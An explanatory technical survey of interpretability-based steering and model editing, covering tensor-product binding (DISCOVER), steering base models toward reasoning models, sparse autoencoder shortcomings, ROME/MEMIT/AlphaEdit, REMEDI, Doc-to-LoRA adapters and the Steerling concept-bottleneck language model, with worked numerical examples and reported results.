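A sum of vectors leaves out how the ideas relate. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" simply as cats plus chase plus dogs, it would represent "dogs chase cats" identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve this by binding each item, or filler, to a role such as subject or object. The binding multiplies every entry of the filler's vector $f$ by every entry of the role's vector $r$, which gives a table of numbers, and the network represents the whole structure as the sum of these tables:

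$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). With fillers as rows and roles as columns, the nouns in the two sentences give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

so the network can tell who is chasing whom. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ then stretch, rotate and shift the result into the network's own activation space, where nobody would recognise it by eye.

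Their method, DISCOVER, fits the vectors in this formula to a network's real activations and then uses them to make edits. To move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", it subtracts the vector for "polite" as an object adjective and adds the one for "polite" as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists", and it did so for 98% of edits of this type. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the network should change the answer from −14 to −34, and arithmetic edits of that type worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language was 90.3%.

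Each edit changes many vectors, because a token's activations also carry information about the tokens before it. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the activations of the token being changed, changing its filler still mostly worked, but changing its role worked much less well. The network apparently spreads information about structure across the sentence.

They also tested whether the network has a general scheme for binding or a separate feature for every pairing, such as scientist-as-subject. They hid certain pairings from DISCOVER while fitting it, then asked it to predict the activations for those pairings. In most cases it did far better than chance, which it could not have done if each pairing had its own arbitrary vector. (The networks themselves had seen the pairings, so this is a test of how they store combinations and not of how they cope with unfamiliar ones.)

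DISCOVER is therefore the best evidence here that researchers can compose representations inside a network. But every edit combined fillers and roles the network already had, producing the equivalent of a sentence or sum it could have received as input. A new concept would require a new filler vector that the later layers could use.

### How much of a reasoning model can steering recover?

Reasoning models give a harder test because they are much better at mathematics than the base models they were trained from. If steering can make a base model equally good at it, the training presumably taught it little that was new. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this on nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

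They first trained small SAEs on the reasoning models' activations, averaged over each sentence, with dictionaries of only 5 to 15 entries. The entries corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each kind, they trained a vector in the base model to make its next word more like the reasoning model's. The base model then solved problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Wherever the two models predicted different next words, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and a small auxiliary network set the strength.

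How much of the gap between base and reasoning model steering recovered depended on how the reasoning model was trained. Four reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward. For these, steering recovered about 76% of the gap, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. Four others were trained by distillation, which means imitating solutions written by a stronger model. For these, the average was 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but the results in their table average to that figure only if QwQ-32B, a model trained both ways, is included.

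Three of the pairs share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so a difference in what the base model already knew can't explain their results. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, their scores were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
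| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The vectors seem to matter for the reason the researchers give. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering affected only about 5–12% of the tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs, and a dozen vectors are too few to supply the answers.

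Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones. The evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning is good, but the steered model depends on the reasoning model for all the timing. The four base models used to test that claim also all belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and other base models may be able to carry out fewer of the steps.

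The second half rests on steering's failure to recover much from distilled models. This may have happened because those models learned new kinds of step, or because the training procedure didn't find the right vectors, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities. The 512 concepts give a reason to take the second explanation seriously, since using a different token turned most failures there into successes. Recovery for distilled models also rose with the size of the base model, which suggests that larger base models already contain at least some of what distillation teaches.

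### What goes wrong with sparse autoencoders

SAEs have been disappointing for steering, despite their promise as a ready-made catalogue of a model's concepts. In "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", as their paper is subtitled, Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and simple directions such as the difference of means. They used AxBench, the benchmark that supplied some of the concepts in the neologism experiments. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a tutorial on steering Llama with SAEs, recounts that SAEs were among the least effective methods in that comparison, despite the fame of the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

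One reason is that an SAE learns to rebuild activations, and the directions that do this best need not be the ones that affect behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained separate steering vectors and used their SAEs only to sort the steps.

The pressure to use few entries also distorts the dictionary. Suppose a network has one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles to it, for snakes, and both are present at strength 1 when it reads "snake". An SAE with a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If it instead learns a combined "snake" entry that points halfway between them, it needs only that entry, and the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" entry then stays at zero for "snake", although it still responds to "sun" and "silver", an effect called absorption. Anyone who labels the "starts with S" entry from its most active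 examples will see only S-words and miss the exception, and switching the entry off won't change how the network represents "snake".

Features can also split. A small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics where a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry, and it isn't obvious which entry, if any, is the model's concept of mathematics. Two dictionaries of the same size can also learn different features. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that large SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The tiny dictionaries that Venhoff and colleagues trained matched 93.3% of the time, so the problem seems to grow with dictionary size.

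### Could single neurons have been readable all along?

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons seemed to have too many unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, disputed that view of neurons in October 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. His example is a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. He reads it as a detector of pointed things, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

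Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can ever guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different when it fires together with another neuron. He gives the deliberately absurd example of a plan to take over the world that involves a neuron for socks. It is also unclear whether the approach would scale to the millions of neurons in current models.

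Even a correct reading of this kind helps less with steering than one might hope, because a neuron's one meaning may not be the one a teacher needs. Someone who strengthens the pointed-things neuron to get more foxes may get cats and pool tables as well.

### Side effects

When two concepts' directions overlap, steering toward one unintentionally changes the other, however the researcher found the directions. Suppose that in the toy layer above, formality depends only on the first activation. Making the prompt more cheerful raised that activation from 2 to 5, so the text also becomes more formal.

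*SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that steering one behaviour could severely disturb others, depending on the combination of method, model and behaviour. *MidSteer* describes a method that replaces one concept with another while changing the rest of the activations as little as possible, and reports that it switches concepts more reliably than ordinary steering.

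The same vector can also act differently on different prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, for every behaviour tested, the vector's effect varied widely across inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended, which an average success rate doesn't show. Some of these vectors may represent only something that happened to accompany the intended concept in the examples, such as the position of the correct answer.

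### Writing the vector into the weights

A steering vector can easily be made permanent. Many layers compute their output as $Wx + b$, where $b$ is a fixed vector of weights called the bias. Adding the steering vector $\alpha d$ to every output is the same as replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha d$, so one can change the bias once instead of intervening each time the model runs. The steering then applies to every input, so a vector for cheerfulness, for example, would push the model toward cheerfulness even when that is inappropriate.

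Further training can change the vector like any other weight. Suppose the new training data favour a neutral tone, and each step of gradient descent shrinks the added component by 1%. A component of 5 falls to 1.8 after 100 steps and to 0.03 after 500. If the data favour no particular tone, training has no reason to change the component, and if they favour cheerfulness, other weights may come to build on it. Later layers can also learn to subtract the vector, which removes the behaviour even though the vector remains in the weights. Some researchers use this adaptation by steering during fine-tuning and removing the vector afterwards.

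A slightly larger edit makes the vector conditional. Adding the product $u v^{\top}$ to a weight matrix changes the layer's output to

$$h' = h + (v \cdot x)\,u$$

which steers along $u$ only as far as the input $x$ points along $v$. Edits this small can matter a great deal. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which adapters of this form, trained across a model, recovered 73–90% of a reasoning model's performance. But a single such edit can respond only to differences that already show up in $x$. If two kinds of chess position produce the same activations at that layer, no choice of $v$ will tell them apart.

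## Writing new facts into the weights: from ROME to adapters generated from activations

A weight edit of the form $u v^{\top}$ can change a fact stored in a language model. For example, if $v$ picks out the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, and $u$ leads the later layers to "Paris", the edited model will place the tower in Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing the two vectors, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) because a matrix of the form $u v^{\top}$ has rank one.

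### Where the model looks up a fact

The ROME researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, retrieves its facts. They used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the answer's probability comes back.

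Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward steps seemed to matter most at that token, where restoring their outputs over consecutive middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that when the model reaches the end of a name, the middle feed-forward layers add what it has learned about the subject, and attention later carries this information to the end of the sentence.

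### A layer as a memory

A feed-forward step uses two matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron activations $k$. The second, $W$, turns that list into the step's output, $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as an associative memory, in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value stored under it. The key for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector that encodes "Seattle" and the tower's other properties. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the memory works when $WK \approx V$.

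ROME assumes that training has already made $W$ the best fit to these pairs, in the sense of least squared error. Such a matrix satisfies

$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while sending the new key $k_*$ exactly to the new value $v_*$. Minimising the error under this constraint adds one term, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$W' K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

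Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, gives $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The requirement that $W'k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction needed to the layer's current output for $k_*$. The vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines which inputs receive the correction, and the denominator scales it so that $k_*$ receives exactly the full correction. $C$ measures how heavily the old keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse makes the edit rely less on the directions they use most. The full set of old keys isn't available, so the researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

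ROME finds $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the neuron activations at the last token. It finds $v_*$ by freezing the model and running gradient descent on the layer's output vector until the model completes the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower. This resembles training a new word's embedding, except that the trained vector is in the middle of the network.

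A layer with two neurons and two outputs is enough to show what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key retrieves itself, and let $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 2)$. The correction is $(0,2) - (1,0) = (-1, 2)$, and the new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

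The key (1, 0) now retrieves (0, 2), as intended. The key (0, 1), at right angles to it, still retrieves (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited one, now retrieves (0, 2) instead of itself. If it belonged to another Seattle landmark, the model would now place that landmark in Paris too.

### How well single edits worked

To test for this kind of spillover, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with paraphrases and neighbours, which are other subjects that share the old answer and should keep it. The columns below show how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited prompt and its paraphrases. For the neighbours, they show how often the old answer still had the higher probability.

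| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Of the methods tested, only ROME did well in all three columns. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was "known for inventing the first vaccine", but it still gave another physicist, Robert Millikan, the same field as before. The model made up the vaccine claim, which fits Curie's new field but was not part of the edit.

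The edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The edit is designed to respond to the key for "Space Needle", and a sentence that starts from Seattle produces a different key.

### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor from the same group, MEMIT, writes thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, its basic update is

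$$W' = W + (V_1 - W K_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

This finds the best compromise between old pairs and new ones, so the layer no longer has to match the new values exactly. In the two-neuron example, the key (1, 0) would retrieve (0.5, 1), halfway between its old value and the new one, and the overlapping key would shift half as far as before.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, refuse the compromise. They first collect the keys of knowledge that must stay the same and then allow only edits that have no effect on those keys at all. In the jargon, they project the edit onto the null space of the protected keys. Suppose the protected key in the example is (0.6, 0.8). Leaving aside a term that keeps edits small, the new matrix becomes

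$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\2&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Now (1, 0) retrieves (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.8) retrieves itself again. The damage has moved to the key (0, 1), which now retrieves (0.75, −0.5). (ROME would give almost the same matrix if the sample text contained (0.6, 0.8) often enough to dominate $C$.) If (0, 1) also needed protection, no direction would be left in which to write anything.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues sample their protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which leaves few directions completely unused. They therefore count a direction as free if the protected keys barely use it. The guarantee also covers only the knowledge in the sample.

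### Writing into the representation of a person

A fact can also enter through the activations. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, describe REMEDI, which writes an attribute into the vector for someone or something the text mentions:

$$h'_{\text{entity}} = h_{\text{entity}} + M h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the model's average representation of a phrase such as "plays the oboe". The matrix $M$ and the vector $b$ transform it into a form that affects later text when added to the representation of a name. The researchers train $M$ and $b$ until the edited model continues "John went to work at" with "the concert hall". They add the result at one token in one layer, so the weights don't change and the edit lasts only for that run.

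In one test, GPT-J was given a sentence from a professional biography and had to rank 28 occupations for the person. It ranked the correct one first 55% of the time, and accuracy rose to 71% when REMEDI wrote the content of the same sentence into the person's representation. The prompt already contained the necessary information, but the model had failed to connect it with the name, so the edit made use of information that was already in the activations. When the sentence was left out of the prompt, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66%, which shows that the vector could replace most of the text.

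REMEDI could also override strong associations. When the prompt stated that Leonhard Euler's field was opera, GPT-J still described a mathematician. After the edit, it described an opera composer born in Venice. The real Euler was born in Basel, so the edit affected his birthplace as well as his profession.

### Editing through features instead of neurons

ROME's keys are patterns over whole layers of neurons, so editing one can disturb whatever else those neurons respond to. Editing sparse features instead might disturb less. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features behind particular facts in two Gemma 2 models. Switching off the most active feature after a feed-forward step lowered the right answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of switching off the top neuron. Their editing method, FeatureEdit,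 uses such features to erase private information, such as an identity number, and does less damage to the model's general abilities than neuron-based methods.

Erasing a fact only requires finding it, but writing one also requires a new value. *SCAN* (2026) supplies the new value using a transcoder, an auxiliary network that uses sparse features to imitate a feed-forward step. It traces which features produced the old answer and changes the vectors those features write. It then adds the difference between the transcoder's old and new outputs to the model's activations, as a steering vector that depends on the input.

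One recent comparison goes against Cammarata's view that single neurons are readable enough. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) reports an attempt to stop a physics model from reacting to certain low-energy neutral particles. Sparse autoencoder features responded to most of these particles but not to ordinary ones. No single neuron did this, and the best one carried only 12% of the model's reaction. An edit based on the features changed 1,533 weights and removed most of the reaction without lowering the model's accuracy on ordinary data.

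### Do the consequences follow?

Someone who learns a fact can usually infer others from it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues call the further changes implied by an edit ripple effects, and they introduce RippleEdits, a benchmark with six kinds of test for them. To illustrate the tests, imagine an edit that adds the fact that the novelist Ana Reis has a brother, Paulo.

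| Kind of test | What the edited model should get right |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Paulo has a sister, Ana |
| Composition from the new answer | Ana's brother works wherever Paulo works |
| Composition towards the subject | The author of Ana's best-known novel has a brother, Paulo |
| Other names for the subject | The same holds under Ana's pen name |
| Preservation | Ana's sister Inês is still her sister |
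| Other relations | Ana's birthplace has not changed |

The leading editing methods often failed to make these changes. A much simpler approach, stating the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights alone, did best. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the models did worst on the two kinds of composition, and performance falls as questions require more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead treats logical generalisation as the hardest kind, and its editing procedure uses explicit logical rules to infer which further facts to edit.

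The way ROME works suggests why composition is hard. The edited layer produces "Paulo" partway through the network, so if the layers that look up where Paulo works come before it, they can't use the answer. When the new fact is in the prompt, every layer can process Paulo's name from the start.

Edits can also change facts they shouldn't. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these side effects mainly to correlations between the model's representations, the counterpart in real models of the overlapping keys in the two-neuron example. These correlations may not match what people consider related, so it's hard to predict from a list of facts which ones an edit will disturb.

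### Does finding a fact tell you where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues object that a successful edit at the suggested place doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit had to go there, or that no other place would have been better. They then compared tracing effects with the success of edits directly and found what their subtitle calls "surprising differences".

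The residual stream helps explain such differences. Later layers read only the running total, with no record of which layer contributed what, so a strong enough vector for "Paris" can outweigh "Seattle" even if it comes from a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact. ROME's formula still works for writing new facts, but its success is weak evidence about how the model stored the original one.

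### What thousands of edits do

A single edit leaves most of a model intact, but damage builds up over successive edits, which would be needed to keep a model up to date. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. The first three columns below are CounterFact scores, as before. The last column is the score on zsRE, a set of ordinary questions, where an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's first choice.

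| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The CounterFact scores make ROME look better than it is. They compare only two answers, so a model that had forgotten everything would get about 50% in each column, and ROME's results are not far from that. The zsRE score shows the collapse more clearly. AlphaEdit did far better, but its neighbours' score still fell by more than 20 points despite its guarantee.

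In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main results, then tested the method with more edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusal of unsafe requests. The method's advantage was uneven on newer model families, which the researchers attribute to design differences that break its assumptions.

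One failed replication concerns whether the models had understood the edits. It used a consistency score, which measures how closely a model's longer texts about the subject resemble texts about things that really have the new property. In the original study, AlphaEdit raised Llama 3 8B's score from 24.1 to 32.4, but in the replication the score went from 3.6 to 3.4. The cause may be a difference in measurement, since even the unedited model's scores are so far apart, but Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open. Until someone settles it, the evidence that AlphaEdit's facts carry over into longer writing is shaky.

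### A network that writes the edit

ROME needs a separate search for every fact, and someone has to break the new information into facts first. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to turn a whole document into a weight edit in one step.

The edit takes the form of a LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation), a sum of a few rank-one matrices:

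$$W' = W + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Each $a_i$ determines which inputs the adapter responds to, and each $b_i$ is what it adds in response. The adapter changes the matrix that ROME edits, the second one in the feed-forward step, but in every layer. With $r = 8$, each layer gains eight pairs that resemble ROME's keys and values. The hypernetwork's training determines these pairs, so they need not correspond to eight facts.

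To make an adapter, the system runs the document through the frozen language model and collects the activations at every layer. For each layer, the hypernetwork has eight learned queries that attend to all of the document's tokens. It converts the result of each query into one $a_i$ and one $b_i$. It processes a long document in pieces and combines their adapters, so the number of pairs grows with the document's length. With the adapter, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

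The hypernetwork learns from a comparison between two versions of the model. One has the document $c$ in its prompt, and the other has only the adapter $H_\phi(c)$. Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ to bring their answers $y$ to a question $x$ as close together as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\;\|\;p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

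KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights. Without a hypernetwork, researchers can pursue the same goal through context distillation, which trains a new adapter for each document. The hypernetwork learns to predict the result of this training. Training the hypernetwork used about 3.2 million documents and passages and took around five days on eight GPUs, but it then produces an adapter in less than a second.

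### What the adapters kept and lost

The main experiments used the small model Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the adapted model's score as a share of the same model's score when the text was in its prompt.

| Test | What it asks for | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | a phrase from a short passage | 81% |
| DROP | counting or arithmetic on a short passage | 66% |
| ROPES | applying a passage's general principle to a situation | 91% |
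| 2WikiMultihopQA | combining facts from long texts | 86% |
| MultiFieldQA | answers from long documents in various fields | 48% |
| QASPER | answers from research papers | 53% |

These shares somewhat overstate how much information the adapters carried, because a model can get part of the score without the text. The comparison with ordinary context distillation is more informative. On 100 SQuAD passages, Doc-to-LoRA kept 87% of the score and took about a tenth of a second to generate each adapter. Context distillation with 100 practice questions per passage kept 65% and took over ten minutes. Doubling the number of pairs to 16 raised Doc-to-LoRA's share on the full SQuAD test to 90%, so some of the loss comes from the adapter's limited size.

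A simplified version of the system could recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text almost perfectly up to about 40,000 tokens, although Gemma's context window holds only 8,000 tokens and the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. Recalling one conspicuous sentence is evidently much easier than retaining a research paper.

The adapters also harmed the model's answers to unrelated questions. In one test, the researchers made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked SQuAD questions without the passages. Gemma scored 0.20 with that sentence in its prompt and 0.10 with the adapter. Context distillation caused no such drop. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to make adapters suited only to questions about the document, because it was trained only on such questions. With Mistral 7B, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor context distillation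 did much better on long documents than the model did without the document.

Later systems have improved on some of this. The generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) coordinates the adapter's parts across layers and beats earlier hypernetworks on questions that need one fact or several, but it still does worse than putting the document in the prompt. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines adapters made from different documents. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Given the true preceding tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents with the adapter, compared with about 63% without it. Nobody has yet measured how much this gain helps on real tasks.

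### A new fact and a new concept

A ROME edit connects two things the network can already represent. The key comes from the network's existing representation of the Space Needle, and the search for $v_*$ can succeed only if the later layers can turn some vector into "Paris". The edit also applies to only one subject, while a concept has to apply to cases that nobody listed in advance. Someone who knows what doomscrolling is can recognise it in a stranger on a train, but a model with a separate edit for every known doomscroller would have no edit that applied to a new one.

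Doc-to-LoRA can go further, because the document could explain doomscrolling, with examples and near misses. The adapter might then let the model use the concept without a definition in its prompt. But the training target is the same model with the document in its prompt, so the adapter can be expected to preserve what the model can do after reading the document, not to improve on it. If the model combined existing concepts into a new one while reading, the adapter could make that combination last, but it wouldn't add a distinction that the model couldn't draw from the text.

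One experiment by Charakorn and colleagues is only an apparent exception, because the model already had the concepts it needed. They generated adapters from the activations of a model that can process images and gave them to the text-only Gemma. Gemma then correctly named the object in a photograph 75% of the time, choosing from ten options, although neither it nor the hypernetwork had been trained on images. Gemma had learned concepts such as chainsaw and church from text, and the adapter supplied the information about which one applied to a particular photograph. Each new photograph required another adapter.

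## Building a model with a layer of named concepts: Steerling

Steering and weight editing start from a trained network, so someone has to search it for the right direction and may find the wrong one. The alternative is to choose the concepts first and train the network to use them to make its predictions. In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of human-labelled concepts from its input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use only those predictions to identify the species.

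*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. All the authors work for the start-up Guide Labs, which developed the model, released it in February 2026 and published the report that summer. The last author, Julius Adebayo, is the company's co-founder and chief executive, and had promoted this approach in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). All the figures below are the company's own.

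### From hidden state to prediction

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Its training hides random tokens in a text and rewards the model for filling them in, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling the gaps within a block in any order. Its concept layer comes after the last transformer layer and splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{named concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{discovered concepts}} + \; \varepsilon$$

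Each named concept has an embedding $K_i$, a set of weights learned in training. A small detector takes $h$ as input and outputs $k_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the concept is present. The discovered concepts work the same way but have no labels, so training determines what each one represents. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the concepts don't account for. There are 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered ones, but the finished model uses only the strongest 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at each token.

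The model scores each possible token $y$ by multiplying $\bar{h}$ by that token's output vector $W_y$, so the score splits into the same three parts. Suppose the model is about to write "deposit" in a text about a rented flat, and its vectors have only two entries. Let $h$ = (2, 1) and $W_{\text{deposit}}$ = (1.5, 0.4). A named concept for tenancy law has the embedding (2, 0) and a strength of 0.9, and a discovered concept has the embedding (0, 1) and a strength of 0.5.

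| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | (1.8, 0) | 2.7 |
| Discovered concept | (0, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3.4 |

The parts add up exactly to $h$ for any set of concepts, because the residual is defined as the remainder. When Steerling runs normally, its output is therefore the same as it would be with the concept layer removed and everything else unchanged.

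Only training can push the model to use the concepts. One loss penalises differences between the detectors' predictions and the labels, a second trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, and a third penalises correlation between the two groups. Training also randomly drops the residual, at first 10% of the time and later 30%, so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. Early in training, the true labels often replace the detectors' predictions, which makes it harder for the model to use a detector labelled "sports", for example, to carry information about something else.

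### Where the names came from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough for this, so the team built one from 6.6 million documents. They cut the documents into passages and had another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, tag each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped the tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

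A label applies to a passage without indicating which tokens express the concept. Training therefore combines the detector's readings $k_t$ for the hidden tokens in a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With readings of 0.5 and 0.6 on two tokens, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

To check whether the names meant something to people, the team showed annotators the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Other annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The names therefore seem good when the words form a recognisable concept, but they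 didn't always form one.

### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors, with and without the layer. For each kind, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. With ten times as much compute, the fitted loss of next-token predictors falls by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%.

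The researchers describe the penalty for adding concepts as a small offset that stays fixed with scale. But the offset is a difference in the slopes of the curves, so the gap between them changes with scale. Taken literally, the slopes imply that the models with concepts eventually overtake the others. The researchers instead attribute the steeper slopes to a handicap in the smallest models, where the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

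The results suggest that the penalty for adding concepts doesn't grow with compute, at least over the range tested. That range is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's summary. Among the small models, the largest compute budget was about 31 times the smallest for those with concepts, and about 17 times for those without. Only Steerling-8B extends the range further, and it has no counterpart trained without concepts. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the small models.

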